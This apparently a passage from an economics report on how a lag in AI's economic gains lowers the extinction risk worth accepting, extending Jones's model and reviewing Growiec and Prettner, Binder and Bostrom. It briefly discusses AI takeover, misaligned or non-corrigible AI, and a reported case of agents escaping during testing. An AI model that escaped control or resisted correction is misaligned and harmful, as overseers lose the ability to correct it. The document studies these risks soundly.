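In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said that it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. The 37% and 6% shares were unchanged from a year earlier, while the share of large organisations rolling out AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%. One would expect this pattern if reorganisation were the slow stage.

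*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three. According to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian news outlet 24 часа, the survey's October 2026 revision covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries and found that 78% of firms used AI, with executives crediting it with adding 0.2% a year to productivity growth.

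Executives may not be good judges of productivity, and a gain might not show up in their firms' accounts. Other evidence is a little more positive. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found a positive relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity across European countries from 2021 to 2025, though this might be because productive firms adopt more AI. Yu and colleagues found no difference in revenue per employee between large American companies that had adopted AI deeply and those that had not, but they did find a J-shape in profits. Technology companies that did not use AI kept 14.4% of revenue as profit on average, compared with 12.4% for those in the middle of adopting it and 17.4% for those that had integrated it deeply. These averages compare different companies, so they can't establish whether AI caused the differences.

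Software shows most clearly where the gains get stuck, because developers record each step of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With the full set of tools, including agents that work on their own, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install).

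The effect of AI coding agents shrank at each step that required human work. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines of code by 741% and the number of pull requests (proposed changes for a colleague to review) by 65%, but the number of releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps had appeared since mid-2025 on four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen.

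This might be because the extra apps are poor or because users need time to find them, and the data cannot separate the two. The study also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, which does not appear in app stores and may account for much of the gain. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said that their organisation had decided not to buy at least one piece of software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Still, software is the field where AI tools are most advanced, and it is hard to see why bottlenecks would be weaker in construction or nursing.

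### Signs of speed

People have taken up chatbots faster than they took up most earlier technologies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. Many of them pay nothing, so the benefit they get barely appears in GDP, even though it arrives almost immediately. These gains are modest, though, compared with the growth that would make a serious risk of catastrophe worth considering.

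Revenue has grown quickly too, although the sourcing is poor. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) above $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios reported a figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. If the report is right, revenue more than tripled within a year. Even so, $70 billion is only about 0.2% of American GDP.

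The money also comes from few customers. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that, in Ramp's data for October 2026, about 1% of the firms in the sample accounted for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned from it. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee a month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Laboratory revenue therefore mostly reflects spending by a small group of technology, finance and start-up companies and is a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

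The most striking sign that the gains may arrive quickly is the recent growth in the use of agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, which show that weekly use of its agents by small and medium-sized firms in the European Union rose more than eightfold between early May and early October 2026, after it introduced ChatGPT Work in July. OpenAI did not disclose the starting level. But small firms usually lag in adoption, and a good product apparently changed their behaviour within months. In Ramp's data, customer support's share of AI spending also rose quickly, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

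### Decades or years

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast, and that this limit is tightest where mistakes are costly. One example is a sepsis prediction tool that many American hospitals installed. It missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it, and it flooded doctors with false alarms. They also distrust headline figures on users. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was assisting with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

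Jones reaches a similar forecast using a different method. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, he and the economist Christopher Tonetti model the economy as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest tasks hold back the rest. They fitted the model to the history of US automation and projected it forward. In their projection, growth speeds up over the next 75 years, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040, and about 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration.

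The logic of slow tasks fits in one formula. Suppose that people and AI each do part of the work, and let *a* be AI's share. Let σ, the elasticity of substitution, measure how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If AI's part of the work became free and instant, output would rise to at most

(1 − a)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25 in software, which makes the exponent −1/3. If AI does half the work, the limit is 1.26, so even unlimited free code would raise output by only 26%. That is in the same region as the 30% increase in releases, although their own model has several stages and this sketch has one. If AI does 90% of the work, the limit is 2.2. At 99% it is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 10.

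So the formula supports the sceptics only as long as people still do some of the work. The limit rises slowly while *a* is moderate and very steeply as *a* approaches 1, and this limit would disappear if AI took over the last human task. People who expect fast diffusion mostly do so because they think AI will reach that point soon. Jones and Tonetti, whose model draws on past automation, assume it will get there much more slowly.

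Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the gains could arrive quickly. Today's chatbots take a lot of tedious work to adopt because firms have to change their workflows. He expected later systems to behave like remote colleagues who join a company, read its documents, use its ordinary software and work on projects. Firms already know how to use a new colleague, and an agent that can do the job needs no new factory. He thought these systems might arrive before firms had finished adapting to the weaker ones, in which case the economic effect would come as a jump.

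AI could also speed up research, which would bring new products sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He acknowledged that some delays would remain, since cells take time to grow, experiments need equipment, and clinical trials need patients and time. But he thought that intelligent enough systems would find ways around many of these limits, for instance with better experiments and more effective drugs that need smaller trials.

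The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle how slowly the gains will arrive. Agents already handle whole pull requests, but a human still has to review them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The agents are also some way short of the colleague Aschenbrenner described. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint could loosen if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over later steps. A sceptic can point to four years of small effects since ChatGPT, but someone who expects a jump would answer that effects should stay small until shortly before it.

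Firms have been good at predicting their own use of AI a few months ahead. Around the end of 2025, 22% of respondents to the Census Bureau's survey expected to use AI within six months, and by July just under 22% did. Firms have been worse at predicting AI's consequences. According to McKinsey, the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce in the 2025 survey was about twice the share who reported an actual decline in 2026. This is a reason to be a little wary when executives now say they expect sizeable gains within three years.

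### A range for the benefit lag

Nobody has yet found a large effect on growth from the models of late 2022, so the lag for them is already four years. David's factories are one guide to when it will end, since their productivity surged when electric motors supplied about half of the power. If the share of American firms using AI keeps rising by eight points a year, half of them will use it by late 2029. An OECD report has a slower path for the organisation's mostly rich members, with about 45% of firms using AI by 2030, according to Коммерсантъ's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). Using AI in one business function is a much weaker condition than running half the machines on it, so firms seem to need a few more years to reorganise. That puts the start of substantial gains in the early 2030s, about ten years after ChatGPT.

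Ten years is therefore a reasonable middle value for L, but L could be much shorter or longer. The cases below cover most of that range.

| Lag (L) | What would have to be true | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Agents do whole jobs without firms reorganising, and help with their own adoption | The eightfold rise in agent use in five months |
| 10 years | Adoption continues at its 2026 pace, and reorganisation follows within a few years | The Census series |
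| 20 years | Reorganisation is as slow as it was for computers, or a little slower | Productivity growth in the 1990s, 15 to 25 years after the key inventions |
| 40 years | Gains wait for new firms, buildings and institutions | Electric motors in factories; Jones and Tonetti's small gains by 2060 |

The three-year case is worth including even though no past technology supports it. It could not describe the models of 2022, but it might describe the much more capable systems that people worry about. The gains would still not be immediate, because such a system would need data centres, and the goods and treatments it designed would take time to make and test. Anyone who thinks that AI will soon do every task that a person can do at a computer should give this case a lot of weight. Based on my reading of the surveys, I would not go below three years.

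Using a single number for L also simplifies a gradual process. Suppose the gains start in year 5 and grow steadily to full size in year 25. At a 4% discount rate, they are worth about the same as gains that arrive at full size in year 14, slightly before the midpoint. So if some gains begin early, a forecast of steady diffusion over two decades implies a lag closer to 10 years than to 20, and using 10 instead of 20 changes how much risk is worth taking.

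## How much does a lag in the gains lower the risk worth taking?

Economic models can estimate how much a lag lowers the risk worth taking, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed value of money and of life. Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) presents two models of how much risk is worth taking. In both, growth starts as soon as the AI does, so the results apply to a lag of zero. Adding a lag shows how much the timing matters.

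In both models, a social planner makes the decision. This imaginary official adds up everyone's expected welfare, counting being dead as zero, and picks the option with the highest total.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

In the simpler model, the planner switches on an AI and chooses how many years, T, to leave it running. Each year it runs, the AI raises consumption at a rate g and adds a hazard δ of extinction. To keep time out of the problem, Jones assumes that people face the whole risk on the first day and, if they survive, consume e^(gT) times as much from then on, with no further growth.

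Suppose the planner is considering one more year of running. It brings a chance δ of extinction, which would cost each person v(c) years of consumption for every year of future life. In return, survivors have consumption that is higher by a fraction g in every future year. The extra year is worth having as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so the planner stops when

v(c) = g/δ

The size of the population and the discount rate affect the cost and the benefit equally, so neither of them changes the answer.

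With growth, g, of 10% a year and a hazard, δ, of 1% a year, g/δ is 10. The value of a year of life, v, is about 6 today and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. So the planner keeps the AI running until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature, γ.

| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of running | Chance of extinction |
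|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, v rises by one each time consumption is multiplied by about 2.7, so v goes from 6 to 10 only when consumption reaches about 55 times today's level. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, so v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level.

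If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones describes both hazards as "completely made up", but with γ = 1, raising the hazard from 1% to 2% cuts the time the planner runs the AI from 40 years to zero. Nobody can currently measure the hazard well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

In Jones's simple model, all growth comes from AI. Tom Houlden (2024) extended the model in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his version, consumption grows at 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and the risk builds up for as long as the AI runs. With γ just above 1, 10% AI growth and a 1% hazard, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With γ = 2, the planner never switches it on. The planner accepts less risk because AI adds only eight points of growth instead of ten, and because the future at stake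 is richer. Houlden found that ordinary growth makes much less difference if AI growth is 30% a year.

Ordinary growth also matters when the benefits lag, since it continues while people wait for the AI boom. But the simple model can't include a lag, because no time passes in it.

### One risk, then faster growth

In Jones's richer model, time does pass. The planner decides once whether to introduce AI. Introducing it carries a one-time risk of extinction, and if people survive, growth jumps immediately from 2% a year to 10% and stays there. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the largest one-time risk at which introducing AI still raises expected welfare:

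δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if nothing goes wrong)

This example assumes γ = 2 and measures welfare in years of today's average consumption. A year of life is worth 6 and the effective discount rate r is 2%, so the whole future would be worth 6/0.02 = 300 if consumption never grew. Ordinary growth of 2% a year adds 25, for a total of 325. Growth of 10% a year adds about 41.7 instead, for a total of 341.7. The AI boom therefore adds 16.7 more than ordinary growth, and the cutoff is 16.7/341.7, or 4.9%.

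The boom adds little because of the curvature of the utility function. Even infinite consumption from tomorrow would bring the total only to 350, and ordinary growth would deliver half of the possible improvement anyway, though more slowly. Infinite consumption therefore raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

For γ = 3, the cutoff is 1.9% with 10% growth and 2.6% with infinite consumption. For γ = 1.01, which Jones uses as a stand-in for logarithmic utility, the cutoffs are 35% and 93%. These figures are for gains in consumption alone, and Jones gets much higher cutoffs if AI also lengthens lives.

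### Adding the lag

From here on, the calculation is this report's own extension of Jones's model. It keeps his assumptions, including that the extinction risk comes on the first day, except that growth stays at 2% for L years before it jumps to 10%.

Before year L, people consume the same amount with or without AI, so those years add nothing to the gain. From year L on, the boom looks like Jones's, except for two differences.

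1. Everything happens L years later, so discounting multiplies the gain by e^(−rL).
2. People are richer when the boom starts. After L years of ordinary growth at a rate g0, which is 2%, they consume e^(g0L) times as much as today. With Jones's utility function, raising someone's consumption by a given percentage is worth c^(1−γ) times as much if they already consume c times as much. This multiplies the gain by e^(−(γ−1)g0L).

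If G(0) is the gain from an immediate boom, the gain from a late one is

G(L) = G(0) × e^(−[r + (γ−1)g0]L)

and, with W as the value of the future without AI, the cutoff is

δ*(L) = G(L) / (W + G(L))

With γ = 2, the gain shrinks by 4% for each year of lag, 2% because of discounting and 2% because people are getting richer. A 20-year lag reduces it from 16.7 to 7.5, or 45% of its original size, which lowers the cutoff to 7.5/(325 + 7.5), or 2.3%.

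With γ = 1.01, the gain shrinks by only about 2% a year, almost entirely because of discounting. With γ = 3, it shrinks by 6% a year.

| Benefit lag (L) | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Jones) | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 years | 34% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| 10 years | 31% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 years | 26% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 30 years | 23% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 40 years | 19% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

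With γ = 2, a ten-year lag lowers the risk worth taking by about a third, and a 20-year lag lowers it by more than half. A three-year lag hardly matters. The proportional effect is largest when γ is high, where the planner is cautious even without a lag. At γ = 1.01, the planner would accept a one-in-four chance of extinction even if the gains were 20 years away.

The lag matters less than γ, the curvature of utility. A 20-year lag roughly halves the highest risk worth taking, while raising γ from 1.01 to 2 divides it by about seven. People who disagree about whether to develop AI quickly may well be disagreeing about γ without realising it.

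### A bigger boom cannot make up for a long wait

With γ = 2, the lag matters even if AI does far more than raise growth to 10%. Immediate infinite consumption would add 25 to the value of the future, and a ten-year wait reduces that gain to 16.8. Infinite consumption that arrives ten years late therefore justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, the same as 10% growth that starts today. If the lag is much longer than ten years, no boom can bring the cutoff back up to 4.9%. With a 20-year lag, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 3.3%.

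A modest gain that comes soon can justify more risk than a much larger one that comes late. Suppose AI doubled everyone's consumption immediately and growth then continued at 2%. At γ = 2, this would justify a risk of 3.7%, more than infinite consumption would justify if it came 20 years from now.

The lag matters much less if utility is nearly logarithmic. With γ = 1.01, infinite consumption could arrive about 160 years late and still be worth as much as 10% growth starting today. Extra consumption then has almost no limit to its value, so a big enough boom can make up for almost any delay. Someone who expects explosive growth and has a γ near 1 therefore has good reason to ignore the lag, whatever the evidence about adoption.

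### Whose decision the lag would change

At γ = 2, a 20-year lag in the gains changes whether AI is worth introducing only for someone who puts the risk between 2.3% and 4.9%. Below that range AI is worth introducing even with the lag, and above it AI isn't worth introducing even without it.

Published estimates of the risk mostly fall outside the range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects several. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at less than 0.01%, and a group of experienced forecasters put it at 0.38%. Dario Amodei has given 10–25%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton about 50%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky more than 95%. If these people accepted Jones's model with γ = 2, a 20-year lag would not change any of their minds about introducing AI.

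One estimate does fall inside that range. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. But these figures allow for the possibility that very powerful AI never arrives, while the model uses the risk given that it does. That risk would be higher, and might exceed 4.9%.

The lag matters more for decisions about particular systems. A single new model might carry a risk of a fraction of a percent and offer a correspondingly small gain in growth. A lag lowers the risk worth taking by the same proportion for a small gain as for a large one, so at γ = 2 a 20-year lag still more than halves it.

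### How much of the fall comes from the mismatch

Only part of the fall from 4.9% to 2.3% comes from the danger arriving before the gains. If the risk and the gains both arrived 20 years from now, there would be no mismatch, but a planner deciding then would still be more cautious than one deciding today, because people would be about 50% richer. At γ = 2, a year of life would be worth 9.4 years of consumption instead of 6, and the cutoff would be 3.2%.

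| Curvature (γ) | Risk and gains both now | Risk and gains both in 20 years | Risk now, gains in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 34% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

At γ = 2, a little over 60% of the fall in the risk worth taking comes from people getting richer, and the rest from the mismatch. At γ = 3, about 80% comes from people getting richer. At γ = 1.01, the mismatch accounts for nearly all of the fall, because over those 20 years a year of life becomes only slightly more valuable relative to consumption.

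This weakens the timing argument as people usually state it. Late gains weaken the case for AI, but much of that effect would remain even if the danger were equally late. Having the danger arrive before the gains lowers the cutoff by roughly another 30%, or by about a fifth in the near-logarithmic case.

The result also depends on when the danger comes. The calculation so far puts all of it on the first day. If the risk is spread evenly over the 20 years before the gains start, the cutoff for the total risk is about 2.7%. Risk spread this way is more like a state risk, and people who die in year 15 of the wait have at least had 15 years of ordinary life.

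Some of the danger might also depend on adoption, as gradual loss of control does. If half of the risk comes on the first day and half when the gains start, the cutoff is again about 2.7%. If only a tenth comes on the first day, the cutoff is 3.1%, close to the 3.2% for no mismatch. So disagreement about when the danger starts can move the cutoff only between 2.3% and 3.2%, a smaller range than the one from disagreement about whether the lag is 10 years or 40.

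Nobody knows how long the lag will be, and that uncertainty makes the cutoff slightly higher than it would be for a known lag of the same average length. If the gains have a 5% chance of starting in any given year, the average lag is 20 years, but the cutoff is about 2.8%, the same as for a certain lag of about 15 years. An early start adds more to the expected gain than an equally late start takes away, because the gain shrinks fastest in the first few years of delay. With even odds of a 3-year or a 40-year lag, the cutoff is about 2.7%, though the average lag is 21.5 years.

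A small chance that very capable AI spreads within a few years has a large effect on the result. Anyone who takes that chance seriously should therefore put a shorter lag into the formula than their average forecast.

### Dangers that come after the gains

Growiec and Prettner differ from Jones mainly in letting the catastrophe come later than the growth, which reverses the order in the timing argument. They study transformative AI, machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their view, growth of 20–30% a year would require people to hand over the important decisions to such machines, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold everything back. They call this handover a takeover and measure time from that point.

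They break down the probability of doom into four parts: the chance that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it then takes over (p2), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p3), and that an AI with good goals turns out not to be corrigible (p4). A corrigible AI is one whose goals people can still correct when new information shows that they were wrong. The total is

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

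If all four are 50%, the probability of doom is 19%. The second term covers an AI that serves people well for a while and then causes a disaster.

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways this could happen. The AI may care about something other than people and use up the energy and materials they need. Its goals may leave out something essential, such as fresh water, or include something lethal. Pollution, dangerous technology or the loss of human purpose may also build up alongside growth, and an AI with fixed goals may do nothing about it. The AI may also stop working after people have forgotten how to manage without it.

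The main case assumes γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3%, and a jump in growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The most risk the planner would accept depends on when the danger comes.

| Form of the danger | What the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| A one-time risk at takeover | At most 0.28% |
| A 0.003% risk at takeover, then a one-time risk in year 50 | At most 1.2% in year 50 |
| Certain extinction at a known date | No earlier than 196 years after takeover |
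| A hazard that rises with consumption towards an upper limit | A limit of at most 0.009% a year |
| A hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption, without limit | None |

Discounting explains the relation between the first three rows. At a discount rate of 3% a year, losing everything after year 196 is about as bad, valued today, as an immediate 0.28% chance of losing everything. Delaying the danger by 50 years therefore lets the planner accept a risk more than four times as large. Delaying the gains lowers the risk the planner will accept, for the same reason.

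Growiec and Prettner's cutoff for an immediate risk is far below Jones's, even though they assume much faster growth. This is mostly because they put a higher value on life. Jones infers v from people's choices, while Growiec and Prettner assume that life has zero value at a subsistence level of consumption and that utility rises with consumption from there. Their published figures can be reproduced almost exactly by assuming that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which is close to American consumption measured in dollars. With γ = 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption.

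If v is 6 and everything else in their main case stays the same, the cutoff is about 16% instead of 0.28%. So their finding that almost no risk is worth taking depends more on the value they implicitly give to life than on their account of how AI could go wrong. Growiec and Prettner note that humanity may reasonably be more averse to extinction than a person is to death, because the species survives individual deaths. That might justify a higher value, but it would be a large coincidence if it justified a factor of 70.

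None of their scenarios includes a benefit lag, since growth speeds up at the moment of takeover. Adding a 20-year lag to their main case lowers the cutoff for an immediate risk from 0.28% to about 0.13%, a proportional drop close to the one in Jones's model. The proportional drop is similar whether life is worth 6 years of consumption or 430.

However, their account gives some reason to doubt that the risks would arrive before the gains. If both the catastrophe and the boom require people to hand over the important decisions, a slow handover delays both.

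They also calculate what the planner would pay to make AI safe. Even with γ = 1, a fairly risk-tolerant value, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year for ever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is so high because, at 30% growth a year, people would make up the loss in about seven years, so the sacrifice is roughly the same as starting seven years behind.

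### What the cutoffs leave out

The models treat everyone as an average American. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept an immediate risk of 10% for immediate growth, compared with 4.9% for the average American. With a 20-year lag, they would still accept 4.8%. But new technologies have usually reached poor countries later, and if the lag there is 40 years, the cutoff drops to 2.2%. The longer lag would cancel out much of poorer people's extra willingness to take risks.

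Adopting AI also costs money before it brings gains. If firms had to divert 5% of household consumption to reorganising their work throughout a 20-year lag, the cutoff at γ = 2 would fall from 2.3% to 2.0%. Small early gains would raise it by a similar amount, so neither omission seems very important.

A more serious problem is that the lag and the risk may be connected. An AI that spread quickly because it could do whole jobs without supervision would also have more opportunities to cause a catastrophe. Cutting the lag from 20 years to 3 raises the cutoff from 2.3% to 4.4%. If the abilities that shorten the lag also double the risk, a gamble that was just worth taking at 2.3% would carry a 4.6% risk, which is above the new cutoff.

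The planner in Jones's model decides only once, but laboratories build a long series of AI systems. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) examines a society that uses the same cutoff at several turning points. If it accepted a 2.3% risk for each of ten new systems, the total chance of extinction would be about 20%. Reusing the cutoff misapplies the model, because each boom leaves less for the next one to add. At γ = 2, a planner who recalculated every time would never accept a total risk above 7.1%, the cutoff for immediate infinite consumption. But a government or company that judged each system separately could easily miss this.

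harsimony also shows how much the answer depends on the value of creating more people. If AI brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the cutoff ranges from 8% to 52%, depending on whether a doubling of the population counts as a doubling of welfare or as something less. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so his consumption-only cutoffs avoid this question.

Jones also notes that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, because extinction would also end everything that would have come afterwards. On that view, the cutoffs should be lower than the ones here, with or without a lag.

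The model also leaves out changes in the risk over time. The planner must introduce AI now or never, and cannot wait while researchers make it safer. In reality, the risk from an AI that is too dangerous today might fall below the cutoff in five years. Deciding whether to wait means comparing what is lost by waiting with how much safer the AI becomes.

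## What would be gained or lost by waiting?

In Jones's model, waiting a year before introducing a risky AI delays the AI boom by a year, which makes it worth less. But people get another year of ordinary life before anyone runs the risk, and the risk may have fallen by then. Waiting is worthwhile when the yearly fall in risk is worth more than what is lost by postponing the gains for a year. A benefit lag reduces that loss, because a boom that is 20 years away is worth less to begin with.

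### The break-even fall in risk

This calculation extends Jones's model and does not appear in his papers. It keeps his calibration with γ = 2 and assumes a 1% risk of extinction at launch.

If the gains are immediate, a boom that starts today is worth 16.7 years of today's consumption, and delaying it by a year loses about 0.65 of those years. The launch also has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and in that case waiting gives them one more year of life. That year is worth 6 years of consumption, so a 1% chance of it is worth 0.06, and the net loss from waiting is 0.59. The launch puts at risk a future worth about 335 years of consumption, so waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least 0.18 percentage points.

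If the gains start 20 years after launch, the boom is worth only 7.5 today, and postponing it by a year loses 0.29. The net loss is 0.23, and a cut of 0.07 points is enough to offset it.

| Benefit lag (L) | Fall in risk that justifies a year's wait | Best wait if the risk falls by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 points | 1 year |
| 3 years | 0.15 points | 2 years |
| 10 years | 0.11 points | 3 years |
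| 20 years | 0.07 points | 5 years |
| 40 years | 0.02 points | 9 years |

The last column shows the cumulative effect over several years. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and researchers cut the remaining risk by a fifth each year. The planner waits one year and launches at a risk of 0.8% if the gains are immediate, but waits five years and launches at 0.33% if they lag by 20 years.

Small risks do not justify much delay. If the economic gains from AI arrive immediately, a risk below about 0.19% does not justify waiting a year, even if the wait would remove the risk completely. If the gains lag by 20 years, the threshold is about 0.09%.

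The case for waiting also depends on the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, the boom is so valuable that waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts a 1% risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points when the gains are immediate, or about 0.5 points when they are 20 years away. Someone with this utility function would rarely want to wait, whether or not the gains lag behind the risks.

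The arithmetic assumes that the risk falls during the wait, which happens only if somebody works to reduce it, and that a year's wait delays the gains by a full year. If firms and hospitals could use the time to prepare, so that the wait delayed the gains by only six months, the break-even with a 20-year lag would drop from 0.07 points to about 0.03.

### When waiting has dangers of its own

The only danger considered so far is the AI itself. If the world also faces other dangers that a safe AI would remove, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, each year of waiting adds to the risk from them. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) includes only a background hazard that builds up over time and a one-time risk at launch. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

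The rule follows from multiplying two probabilities. If the background hazard is h a year and the risk at launch is p, the chance of surviving both is e^(−ht) × (1 − p), where t is the length of the wait in years. Waiting raises this chance as long as 1 − p, the chance of a safe launch, grows at a yearly percentage rate above h. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk of 10%, waiting raises the chance of survival as long as the launch risk falls by more than 0.09 percentage points a year.

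A benefit lag makes no difference to Binder's rule, which considers only survival. If the AI took 20 years to remove the background danger, people would live with that danger for 20 years after launch whatever the launch date, so the lag would not favour one date over another. The lag mattered in the example based on Jones's model because that example discounts the future and allows for people getting richer.

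The two approaches can be combined. If a launch would immediately end a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the break-even for a 20-year lag rises from 0.07 points to about 0.17. But the hazard counts against waiting only if the new AI would end it, so people who expect the danger from stolen or freely downloadable models to continue after a launch should exclude it.

### How long Bostrom would wait

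In Bostrom's timing model, the danger of waiting is that people die ordinary deaths before superintelligence could extend their lives, rather than that an asteroid or war causes extinction. He sets the death rate at one in 40 a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years, and assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence would cut it to one in 1,400.

Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe today, s the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m0 and m1 the death rates before and after launch. Before he adds discounting, Bostrom's best wait is

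t* = (1/s) × ln[p0(m0 + s)/(m0 − m1)]

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. The formula gives these results, in years:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk 5% today | Risk 20% today | Risk 50% today | Risk 80% today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 0 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

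Most of the waits are under ten years. They are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very quickly, the risk is soon low enough to launch, and if it hardly improves, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the planner launches once it is down to about 19%. At that point, another year would cut the risk by a little under two percentage points, but about 2.4% of people would die before they could benefit.

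These are averages over people with different interests. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. By his formula, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years would wait about four months, and someone who expects another 60 would wait almost 13 years.

In Bostrom's model, deaths fall as soon as the launch succeeds, so there is no benefit lag. If they fell 20 years later instead, because treatments need trials and factories, the best wait in the 50% and 10% case would rise only from 9.4 years to 9.5. People would still stand to gain more than a thousand years of life, and without discounting, a 20-year delay hardly reduces that gain. So the lag is only a weak reason to wait when the gains are very long lives, though it is a strong one when they are extra consumption.

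### Early or late in development

Researchers may learn more from a pause at one stage of development than at another. Bostrom divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI close to superintelligence, so safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. In Phase 2, somebody could deploy AGI but has not yet done so.

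He expects safety work to speed up sharply at that point, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He splits Phase 2 into four stages:

- 2a, a few weeks or months of very rapid progress;
- 2b, about a year of fast progress;
- 2c, several years at roughly the pace of Phase 1;
- 2d, an indefinite period of very slow progress.

The best pause then usually lasts months or a few years and falls at the start of Phase 2. If the planner can speed up Phase 1, doing so is often worthwhile because it brings the productive stage sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not present it as a policy proposal, partly because nobody controls the timing and a badly run pause could do harm, for example by coming too early and using up people's patience, or by driving the work to less careful developers.

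He also thinks the length of the pause should depend on test results. In his version with testing, a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes three tests in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 51% of the time. These tests can identify a terrible system but are poor at distinguishing a risky one from a fairly safe one. They still help, because the planner can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures.

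The advice to hurry through Phase 1 depends on the catastrophe happening at launch. If a system can escape while its makers are testing it, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale in July 2026, part of the danger comes before the pause starts. Bostrom does model a more dangerous Phase 2, in which the spread of near-AGI systems raises the death rate, and this makes his pauses shorter. But he doesn't include the risk from creating the system.

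Gan models one laboratory during a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The laboratory faces both state risk and step risk, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces both.

A month's pause in this model is worth taking when

m × A > w

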